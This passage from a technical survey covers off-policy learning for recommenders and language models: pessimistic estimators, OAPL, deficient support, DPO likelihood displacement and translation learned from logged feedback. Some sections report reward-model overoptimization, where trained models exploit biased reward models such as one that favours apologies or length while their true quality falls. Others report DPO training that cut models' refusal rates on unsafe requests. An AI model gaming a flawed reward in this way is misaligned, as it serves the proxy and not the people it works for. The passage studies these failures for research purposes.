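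To train a policy from scratch, the researchers used a variant that smooths only the inverse propensity and adds a KL penalty between parameter distributions, like London and Sandler's. On average over 200 trials, the trained policies closed 37% of the gap between the logging policy's reward and a perfect reward, and the bound guaranteed 26%. The strongest competing method trained equally good policies but gave a weaker guarantee. Pessimism helps little when the obstacle is optimization, which Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, considers the main bottleneck in large catalogs.

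*Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the method to policies that an operator repeatedly retrains on all past data and redeploys. Each record keeps the propensity of the policy that produced it. The paper also points out that the bound on the original method's shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, even if the logging policy is already optimal. An adjusted estimator converges faster under mild conditions.

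Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose a rival for logs with noisy propensities or extreme rewards:

$$\frac1\lambda\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\lambda w_i r_i}\right), \qquad \lambda < 0.$$

With $\lambda = -0.1$, the formula gives "always C" an estimated value of 0.10, and that estimate would stay the same however large the weight of C's record became. With a positive $\lambda$, the formula gives the largest values more influence instead of ignoring them, as happens in one of the language-model methods below.

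### Pessimistic rewards from comparisons

Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave an early theoretical result on pessimism for preference data. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is linear in known features of a response. They fit the coefficients and construct a confidence region around them, which is wide in any direction where the compared responses hardly differed. They then value each policy using the coefficients in the region that give it the lowest expected reward.

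For a linear reward, this means subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty, as Jeunen and Goethals do, but the deduction applies to the policy's average rather than to each item separately. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the comparisons cover a good policy, a policy that only maximizes the fitted reward can fail where the pessimistic one succeeds.

### Training on old answers without importance weights

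The Criteo researchers' work on language models uses answers checked by a program rather than human preference pairs. An older copy of the model, which is the logging policy $\mu$, writes several answers to each problem.

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, train on such answers with a method called OAPL (Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy). They start from the KL-penalized objective but measure the divergence from $\mu$ instead of from a permanent reference model. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy satisfies

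$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)} = r(x,a) - V^*(x), \qquad V^*(x) = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,a)/\beta}\big].$$

The right-hand side of the first equation is an advantage, meaning a reward minus a baseline. OAPL estimates $V^*$ from the $G$ answers to the same problem,

$$\hat V = \beta\log\left(\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^G e^{r_j/\beta}\right),$$

and then minimizes the squared difference between the two sides:

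$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x)}{\mu(a_i \mid x)} - (r_i - \hat V)\right)^2\right].$$

If $\hat V$ were exact, this would be the consistent update without weights that Cao and colleagues describe, with $\beta\log Z$ as the baseline.

In practice, Ritter and colleagues use two different values of $\beta$. For the mathematics experiments, they tried four combinations and chose 1 for estimating $\hat V$ and 0.001 for the factor in front of the log ratio.

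OAPL was used to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems, with eight answers per problem. The copy of the model that writes the answers was updated only every 50 steps. The comparison model was trained using GRPO with importance weights, on answers at most one step old. On three sets of competition problems, the OAPL model had higher accuracy with one attempt per problem and with the best of five or ten. The GRPO model's entropy, a measure of the variety in its answers, collapsed during training, while the OAPL model's did not. OAPL training also remained stable with updates every 100 steps.

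In the programming experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the researchers dropped the problems it never solved. They trained the model on this fixed set for about 400 steps, then had the updated model write answers to 4,000 problems and trained on those for four more passes. On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, the final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 answers, compared with about 650,000 for DeepCoder.

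The efficiency gain is somewhat smaller than these numbers indicate, because some of DeepCoder's training answers had a shorter length limit. Ritter and colleagues also reported the best of four checkpoints. They could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score of 60.6%, so they compared against a lower score.

### The policy that OAPL aims for

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think*, ask where such training ends up when the baseline is not exact. Expanding the square shows that OAPL's loss is equivalent to maximizing

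$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\left[A(x,a)\log\pi(a \mid x) - \frac\beta2\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)}\right)^2\right],$$

where $A$ is whatever advantage the developer has chosen. Write $\rho$ for the ratio $\pi/\mu$. If the policy can set each answer's probability separately, the optimum satisfies

$$\log\rho(a) + \tau\,\rho(a) = \frac{A(x,a)}{\beta},$$

where $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\rho$ averages 1 under the logging policy, averaging this equation over the older copy's answers gives

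$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_\mu[A]}{\beta} + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi).$$

Adding a constant to every advantage therefore changes $\tau$, and with it the policy that training aims for.

| $\tau$ | Growth of the probability ratio as the advantage rises | Character of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Eventually linear | Pessimistic |
| Zero | Exponential | The KL solution |
| Negative | Faster than exponential | Unstable |

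At $\tau = 1$, the target is the Lambert solution of χPO. More generally, the chi-squared term has weight $\beta\tau$, and a shifted baseline also introduces this term. In the A/B/C log with $\beta = 0.1$, subtracting the exact $V^*$ makes $\tau$ zero and gives C a probability of 50%. Subtracting the average reward instead makes $\tau$ about 0.18 and reduces C's probability to 12%.

A negative $\tau$ is dangerous because a tiny error in the advantage can produce an enormous change in the target. A small change in $A/\beta$ changes the ratio by $\rho/(1+\tau\rho)$ times as much, and when $\tau$ is negative, the denominator can approach zero.

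OAPL's formula puts it in this unstable regime. Within each group of answers, the values of $e^{(r_i-\hat V)/\beta}$ average exactly 1. But $\hat V$ varies from group to group, and training depends on each answer's advantage averaged over the groups in which it appears. The exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials, so the exponentials of these averaged advantages have a mean below 1 unless the rewards are all equal. $\tau$ then has to be negative to bring the total probability back up to 1.

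The target can be moderate even in a case that is "unstable" in this sense. If the older copy keeps generating new groups of four responses with the rewards recorded in the A/B/C log, $\tau$ is only about −0.07 and C's target probability is 5.5%. That probability must stay far below 50% because no advantage in a group of four can exceed $\beta\log 4$.

### Shifting the advantage by β

Sakhi and colleagues propose replacing OAPL's advantage with

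$$A_i = r_i - \bar r + \beta,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group. The advantages then average $\beta$, so $\tau$ equals $1 + \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ and is always at least 1. With the average reward of the whole A/B/C log as $\bar r$, C's probability falls to 4.1%.

The change is easiest to see in a group of four answers, two right (reward 1) and two wrong (reward 0), with $\beta = 0.001$.

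| Advantage | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| OAPL with one $\beta$ | 0.0007 | −0.9993 |
| OAPL with 1 for estimating $\hat V$, as Ritter and colleagues ran it | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Average reward with a shift of $\beta$ | 0.501 | −0.499 |

When OAPL uses a single small $\beta$, its baseline nearly equals the best reward in the group. As with any baseline that is too high, the model then learns almost nothing from right answers and mainly learns to avoid wrong ones. Estimating $\hat V$ with a much larger $\beta$ moves the baseline back toward the average reward. The theory behind OAPL does not explain why this adjustment works, but Sakhi and colleagues conclude that it restores pessimism. Their own version restores pessimism without a second $\beta$ to tune.

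The table also suggests a simpler explanation for any gain in stability. When rewards are only right or wrong, the targets are nearly the same, so the path that training takes toward them, particularly the balance between learning from successes and from failures, probably matters more than the choice of target. For example, if half of the older copy's answers are right and $\beta$ is 0.1, the KL solution gives right answers 99.995% of the probability and the shifted version, with large groups, gives them 99.1%. No target can more than double the probability of right answers here, so the difference between linear and exponential growth hardly matters.

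Pessimism also protects against a different error in training reasoning models than in recommendation. C's high reward in the log was luck, so a pessimistic operator is right to doubt it. There is no such reason to doubt the reward for a correct solution to a mathematics problem, because the solution really is correct. Here, pessimism keeps the policy from concentrating on the few correct solutions the older copy happened to write and losing the variety it needs to find others.

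### Experiments with stale answers

Sakhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics problems that Ritter and colleagues used, with four answers per problem and at most 4,096 tokens per answer. They measured average accuracy on a mixture of four other mathematics problem sets, along with the entropy of the model's answers.

In one comparison, the answers came from a copy of the model that was 32 steps old, and $\beta$ was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. The shifted version trained stably at all three values. OAPL became unstable at the small values, where regularization is weak. Its entropy collapsed quickly and its accuracy suffered, while the shifted version kept improving.

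In the other comparison, the copy was 32, 128 or 256 steps old. The shifted version reached higher accuracy and maintained reasonable entropy. OAPL's entropy collapsed at some lags and grew uncontrollably at others, and either way its accuracy was lower or erratic.

These results agree with the theory's prediction that OAPL's nominal advantage is fragile, but they cover only one model, one subject and groups of four. The paper presents them as training curves without stating how many times the researchers repeated each run. Small groups also increase the error in $\hat V$, which puts OAPL at a disadvantage.

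The more serious limitation is that the experiments used OAPL with a single $\beta$ as the baseline. Ritter and colleagues had used two very different values and trained stably with lags of up to about 400 steps, and that version is already pessimistic according to Sakhi and colleagues' own analysis. The experiments therefore give good reason not to use OAPL exactly as derived, but they do not show that the shift by $\beta$ improves on OAPL as Ritter and colleagues ran it.

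## Probability and reward estimates for responses missing from the data

Pessimistic methods lower the estimates of actions that appear only a few times in the log. An action that never appears has no logged data, so its estimated value depends on what the method assumes about missing actions. Recommender researchers have studied this case directly. The case arises constantly for language models, because almost everything a model could write is missing from its training data.

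### Logs in which some actions had no chance

A recommender with a large catalog often shows each user only a small selection and gives every other item a probability of zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, examine what happens when an operator learns from such a log. Let $U(x)$ be the set of actions with a propensity of zero in context $x$. However long the log grows, the IPS estimate is wrong on average by

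$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)] - V(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a\in U(x)}\pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big].$$

In effect, IPS gives each of these actions a reward of zero, and whether that is cautious depends on the reward scale. Suppose the A/B/C example had a fourth response, D, with a true mean reward of 0.2 and a propensity of zero. The IPS estimate for "always D" is 0, below the 0.6 for "always B". Suppose the operator then subtracts 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0. In a long log, the estimate for "always B" is −0.4 but the estimate for "always D" is still 0, so the operator picks D, the worst response.

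The support divergence of a policy is the average probability it gives to actions in $U(x)$. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that for some rewards, IPS can select a policy that falls short of the best candidate even with unlimited data. The gap can equal the range of rewards times the largest support divergence among the candidates. Capping the weights or penalizing variance does not help, because "always D" has a weight of zero on every record.

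"Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support" compares three remedies. The most direct is to restrict the actions by setting the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescaling the rest. The system must then compute the old policy's probabilities for every new user and, after several rounds of retraining, those of every earlier policy too. It also can never recommend an item that the old policy never showed, even if very similar items did well.

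The second remedy is to extrapolate rewards, which adds an estimate for the missing actions to IPS:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[w_i r_i + \sum_{a\in U(x_i)}\pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)\Big].$$

Conservative extrapolation sets $\hat r$ to the lowest possible reward, so D would count as −1 on the shifted scale. If the lowest reward is 0, this is the same as plain IPS. Regression extrapolation uses a reward model fitted to the log. The doubly robust estimator does this automatically, because it applies no correction to an action without records, which leaves the predicted reward unchanged.

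The third remedy is to restrict the policy, by limiting its support divergence to some small number $\kappa$. The operator does not need to know which actions lacked support, because the average weight $S$ reveals their total probability:

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = 1 - \text{support divergence}.$$

A policy that writes B half the time and D half the time has an expected $S$ of 0.5. Its self-normalized estimate is 0.6, the value of B alone, but its true value is 0.4. The estimate is too high because dividing by $S$ amounts to assuming that the missing half is as good as the recorded half. Keeping $S$ above roughly $1-\kappa$ leads to the same training procedure as BanditNet, which Joachims and colleagues designed to counter propensity overfitting.

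Sachdeva and colleagues compared the remedies on CIFAR-10 and a credit-card dataset with eight actions. They made a trained logging policy more and more deterministic and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support, and much worse when the rewards ran from −1 to 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it often removed the best one. The doubly robust estimator and policy restriction did well on both datasets. Hiding some input features from the reward model hurt the methods that relied on it but did not affect policy restriction. As the share of unsupported actions on CIFAR-10 rose from 43% to 81%, test accuracy with policy restriction fell only from 88.4% to 84.7%.

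Policy restriction requires choosing how strongly to restrict the policy without knowing the missing rewards. One approach estimates those rewards from the supported actions with the lowest propensities. This is a guess, but on CIFAR-10, when most actions lacked support, it worked better than assuming worst-case rewards.

### Responses too rare to be sampled

A language model picks each token with a softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores and rescales the results to sum to 1. Exponentials are never zero, so in principle every response has a positive propensity and IPS is unbiased.

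For a very rare response, an estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in every log. Suppose a response has a propensity of one in a billion and always earns a reward of 1, and the log has a million records. In 99.9% of such logs the response never appears, and the estimated reward of a policy that always writes it is 0. In nearly all of the rest it appears once, and the estimate is 1,000. The average over all logs is the correct value of 1.

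The check on $S$ fails for the same reason. Sachdeva and colleagues' guarantee for it depends on the lowest propensity among supported actions. If that propensity is 0.01, controlling the support divergence to within 0.05 at 95% confidence requires about 7.4 million records, and the number grows with the square of one over the propensity. A language model's rarest responses have such low propensities that the guarantee would require an impractical number of records.

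Individual responses are probably the wrong unit of analysis, since a long text almost never occurs twice. A dataset may lack one particular polite refusal and still contain thousands of others. The reward model or the policy therefore has to generalize correctly from responses in the data to those outside it.

### Reward models under optimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure how this goes wrong, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked its score under the gold model.

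They optimized in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

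Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Here too, coverage can be poor even when the KL divergence is moderate. Best-of-60,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 10, but if no two responses have the same score, its coverage number is $n^2/(2n-1)$, or about 30,000. The reward model's average error on the selected responses could therefore be more than 170 times its typical error on ordinary ones.

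Direct methods have the same problem, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two methods with other loss functions. GPT-4 compared their summaries with the dataset's own. As the models moved away from the reference policy, win rates rose and then fell. When the penalty for moving away was weak, most runs peaked after training on a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the squared-loss method was the most stable.

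Ordinary checks during training would not have caught this. The DPO models' accuracy at predicting preferences had little or no relation to their win rates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good accuracy on held-out comparisons does not guarantee good results on the responses that optimization leads to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Such a bias may barely reduce accuracy on the original data and still dominate what the trained model writes.

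The newest measurements concern the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ sampling reached for any $n$ up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and $\log M$ nearly as much (99.0%), compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

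Their theory derives this from a model in which extrapolation is impossible. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, so a comparison provides no information about any response outside it, and such responses are average in expectation. A policy can therefore beat the average only by choosing among the responses in the comparisons, of which there are at most $2M$. If a share $p$ of all responses suits a given prompt, and the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$, its expected gain is at most

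$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The practical advice is to let the KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The good fit does not confirm the mechanism. The test prompts were all new, so the reward models had to extrapolate to every response they scored. The gains also overstate what a developer could expect, because the researchers used the gold scores to choose the best $n$.

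Overoptimization also occurs when responses are rewarded for satisfying written criteria, rather than by a reward model trained on comparisons. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trains a model with such rewards and tests it on medical questions unlike those in training. The true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the score being optimized rose to 72%.

### How DPO moves probability to unseen responses

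The DPO loss ignores responses outside the pairs, whereas IPS counts them as zero. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) give an example with three responses in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* The reference policy writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, and the only pair in the data prefers the first to the second. A policy that writes the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimizes the DPO loss, because the rejected response has a probability of zero. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty could not produce this policy, because the penalty for writing the third response would be infinite.

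The example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. If the third response has a tiny reference probability, the same policy is a KL solution for some reward function that fits the pair equally well, so training with a reward model could produce that policy too. DPO and reinforcement learning still differ in practice because reinforcement learning samples from the current model, so the KL penalty applies to the third response once it starts to appear. In a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that both DPO and the reward model overrated some uncovered responses. DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23, whereas reinforcement learning kept such responses rare.

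The loss does not determine where the remaining probability goes, so that depends on the model's internal structure. Suppose first that the model could set the score of each response separately, with probabilities of 0.1 for the preferred response, 0.6 for the rejected one and 0.3 for an unseen one. A DPO step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the probabilities become 0.34, 0.28 and 0.38. The unseen response's probability rises because the rejected one's was so high to begin with. With further training, however, the preferred response would end up with nearly all the probability.

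A real language model cannot set each token's score separately. It computes a hidden vector from the text so far, and each next token's score is the product of that vector with the token's fixed or slowly changing vector. Changing the hidden vector to favor one token therefore changes the scores of all the others. Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number, with 1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden value in the direction of $-1-(-2) = 1$, which raises the score of Yes.

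| | Yes | No | Never | Odds of No against Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 85% | 10% | 8.5 |
| Hidden value up by 1 | 29% | 68% | 3% | 23 |
| Hidden value up by 2 | 76% | 24% | 0.4% | 63 |

The DPO loss falls at each step because "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never". But "No", the preferred token, loses most of its probability to its opposite, "Yes".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, observed this in real models and call it likelihood displacement. They trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Earlier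 explanations were limited model capacity and the interaction of many training examples, but neither can fully explain a drop that occurs with one prompt and one-token answers.

For longer responses, their analysis also involves the hidden vectors at every position. It leads to a score for how similar two responses look to the model. Let $h_+$ be the sum of the hidden vectors along the preferred response and $h_-$ the same sum for the rejected one. The score is

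$$\langle h_+, h_-\rangle - \|h_+\|^2 .$$

In tests on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always produced a larger drop in the probability of preferred responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the drop.

In their most worrying experiment, the researchers tried to make two models better at refusing unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and an automated judge marked refusals as preferable. The models already refused often, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts, and DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over the other. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusal rates on new prompts fell by similar amounts.

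The reference policy had generated all of these responses, so the failure did not come from using another model's data. Most of the pairs contained no response that complied with the request, so nothing in them discouraged compliance. Training only on pairs of two compliant responses caused the same drop.

Displacement is not always harmful. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the reference policy has learned to imitate the preferred responses, the average log-probability of those responses has to fall when the model moves away from that policy. In their experiments, win rates improved at first as the log-probability fell and declined only later. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) considers displacement a particular risk in mathematics because few responses there are correct.

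Under DPO, a preferred response that starts losing probability usually keeps losing it. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the preferred responses that had become less likely after one pass through a summarization dataset. Under DPO, 99.99% of them became even less likely in the second pass, compared with 10.91% under a modified loss.

### Which remedies correspond

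Most of the remedies for language models resemble one of the three for recommenders, though none is identical.

| Language-model remedy | Recommender remedy | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy | Restricting the actions | Rare responses become less accessible but not impossible |
| Reward model, fixed or updated during training | Regression extrapolation | The model extrapolates to nearly every response, not just to some |
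| Pessimistic reward fitting, or DPO with a supervised term | Conservative extrapolation | Rewards of missing responses fall only as far as the fit allows |
| KL or chi-squared penalty, displacement-resistant losses | Restricting the policy | The limit is on distance from the reference policy, not on the probability of missing responses |
| Removing pairs of similar responses | None | |
| Collecting fresh responses | None | |

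Best-of-$n$ sampling can make a response at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so it practically excludes responses that policy almost never writes. Restricting actions in a recommender risks excluding the best item, whereas best-of-$n$ sampling with a large $n$ still selects overrated responses, as Gao and colleagues' results show.

The closest match for conservative extrapolation is the work of Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) on corrupted preferences. Their pessimistic term lowers the reward of responses that a chosen baseline policy seldom generates. If that baseline represents the data, these are the missing responses. Sachdeva and colleagues assign the worst possible reward to actions missing from the data. A language model with shared parameters cannot do that, because lowering the reward of a missing response also affects similar responses in the data.

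Policy restriction did best in the recommender experiments when the reward model was poor, but it is the hardest of the three to transfer. Operators can use $S$ to measure the probability given to unsupported actions. The KL penalty doesn't measure this, and even χPO only limits how much likelier each response can become. A policy could stay within that limit and still shift a lot of probability toward many individually rare responses.

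Filtering the data has no counterpart in recommender learning because it changes neither the rewards nor the range of policies. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores. This prevented the drop in refusals and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did. When they kept more than about 15% of the pairs, refusal rates fell again. The problem arises from comparing two responses to the same prompt, and a recommender log with one reward per action contains no such pairs.

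### What fresh responses change

Sampling new responses from the current model directly addresses the gaps in the data. If probability has moved to responses outside the old data, the new data will contain them, and a judge can give them low scores. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) takes this approach to incomplete recommender logs.

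The experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give the clearest comparison. Refreshing the responses produced large gains on Math500 and AlpacaEval. The pattern was similar on two other sets of mathematics problems and on ArenaHard, which uses a judging model to score answers to difficult user requests.

| Test | Before tuning | DPO, responses written in advance | DPO, synced every 10 updates | DPO, synced at every update |
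|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 32.0 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 39.6 |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 31.4 | 32.9 |

The AMC23 differences are within the margin of error, but the others are not. GRPO, which has a quite different loss, scored 59.1, 38.8 and 33.6 when trained on fresh responses, so the age of the data mattered more than the method. In the mathematics experiments with refreshed responses, the probability of preferred responses did not fall much, and adding a supervised term did not help. This suggests that fresh responses already removed most of the displacement that the term is meant to prevent.

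However, generating new responses does not correct errors in the reward model. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin and colleagues used a fixed reward model biased toward long answers, and the responses grew longer during training. A model trained only on those requests also got worse at mathematics, with its Math500 score falling from 47.4% to 35.0%.

Xu and colleagues found similar gains and limits when they trained Llama 2 7B on a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. After DPO on the fixed data, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. The share rose to 86.7% after one round of training on new responses that the model wrote and a reward model labeled, and to 99.7% after two. Reinforcement learning with PPO, which samples from the current model throughout training, reached 99.5% and gave more helpful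 answers.

On competitive programming problems, DPO lowered performance even when it was repeated with new responses. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of the test problems before preference training. After DPO on fixed pairs, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code. Repeated DPO with new responses reached only 3.2%, while PPO reached 22.4%. Xu and colleagues had tuned PPO with particular care, which may explain part of the gap between PPO and DPO.

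Even with perfect judgments of fresh responses, a model can learn only so much, because it receives feedback only on what it writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* with an example in which there are two possible responses and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy in each round, adds the comparison to its data and retrains. With constant probability, the policy remains at least 1/8 short of the best KL-penalized value for $\frac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.01$ and about 36 billion at $\beta = 0.005$.

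Until the better response appears in the data, every pair contains the same response twice. The two log ratios in the DPO loss then cancel, the gradient is zero, and a model that started at the reference policy stays there. Suppose the better response has a reference probability of one in a million, its reward is higher by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The KL solution would produce it 99.8% of the time, but it takes 500,000 pairs on average to appear once.

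Xie and colleagues therefore add a bonus for exploration. In each round, the model is compared with a response from the reference policy, and the new loss contains the term

$$\alpha\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde a_i \mid x_i),$$

where the $\tilde a_i$ are those reference responses and $\alpha$ is positive. Minimizing this makes familiar responses less likely and leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. It is the supervised term used for pessimism, with the opposite sign, because online training can still get feedback on unfamiliar responses. Under suitable conditions, the method provably approaches the best policy even if the reference policy covers it poorly, and in a first experiment it matched other online versions of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

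## Translation and text personalization trained on logged user feedback

Researchers were using counterfactual learning to train text generators six years before DPO. They started with machine translation because free web translation services can collect large numbers of clicks and ratings. Later work applied the same methods to choosing prompts, and several groups have since trained chat models on the reactions of real users. Most users in these chat logs never react, a difficulty that the earlier cases did not have.

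### Translation logs without randomness

A commercial translation service normally shows only the translation its model considers best, since trying out others would mean showing users worse ones. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, studied what a new system can learn from such a log. The old system gave the recorded translation a propensity of 1 and every alternative a propensity of 0. Each importance weight is then just the new policy's probability of the recorded translation, and the IPS estimate becomes

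$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\pi(a_i \mid x_i).$$

The old system produces only one translation per sentence, so all others lack support and the log contains no direct evidence about them. If rewards are positive, this leads to propensity overfitting. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler prove in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* (2017) that the estimate is then highest for a policy that copies every logged translation, including the bad ones, and so reproduces the old system.

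Self-normalization, which here means dividing by the average probability of the recorded translations, removes the incentive to copy bad translations but has its own degenerate solution. Suppose two recorded translations scored 0.9 and 0.8. A policy that gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the second a probability of 0 has a self-normalized estimate of 0.9, the highest possible. This policy never produces the second translation, although it is good, and the objective does not determine what the policy produces instead.

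The remedy is a reward model $\hat r$ that also scores translations missing from the log. With $\bar\pi$ for the average probability of the recorded translations, the new objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\big(r_i - c\,\hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\bar\pi} + c\sum_a \hat r(x_i,a)\,\pi(a \mid x_i)\Big].$$

This is the doubly robust estimator adapted to a log without randomness. The number $c$ is either 1 or the value that minimizes the variance, $\mathrm{Cov}(r,\hat r)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$. The second term penalizes moving probability to translations with low predicted rewards.

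Lawrence and colleagues tested these objectives with simulated feedback. A system trained on other kinds of text translated German TED talks and French news into English, one sentence at a time. The reward was each translation's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The table gives BLEU scores, from 0 to 100, on separate test sentences.

| Training | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
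| Starting system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Self-normalized objective | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With a reward model, $c = 1$ | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With a reward model, fitted $c$ | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| Tuned on the reference translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

On the TED talks, the best method got more than two thirds of the gain that reference translations made possible. Randomness in the log would hardly have helped, since sampling translations at random and using the true propensities gave gains of 0.58, 2.04 and 2.09 points.

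They attribute this to variety in the source sentences. The same word or phrase is translated differently in different sentences, so the log contains some exploration even though the system never experimented. It probably also matters that the researchers adjusted only 12 weights for the TED talks and 14 for the news, using 122,000 and 30,000 sentences. Having so few weights may also explain why a poor reward model was good enough. On the TED talks, its typical error for a single sentence was 15 BLEU points, but the errors largely canceled out, leaving an average error of 0.67. A large neural network could fit the individual errors.

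Estimating the value of a given system was harder than improving one. Six estimates of the BLEU score of the system tuned on references used 10,000 randomly sampled translations. Five were wrong by 4 to 8 points, more than the roughly 3-point difference between that system and the starting one.

### Star ratings and searches on eBay

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) moved from simulated feedback to real users and from a small linear model to a neural network. eBay translates English product titles into Spanish and lets users rate a translation from one to five stars. The log had 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

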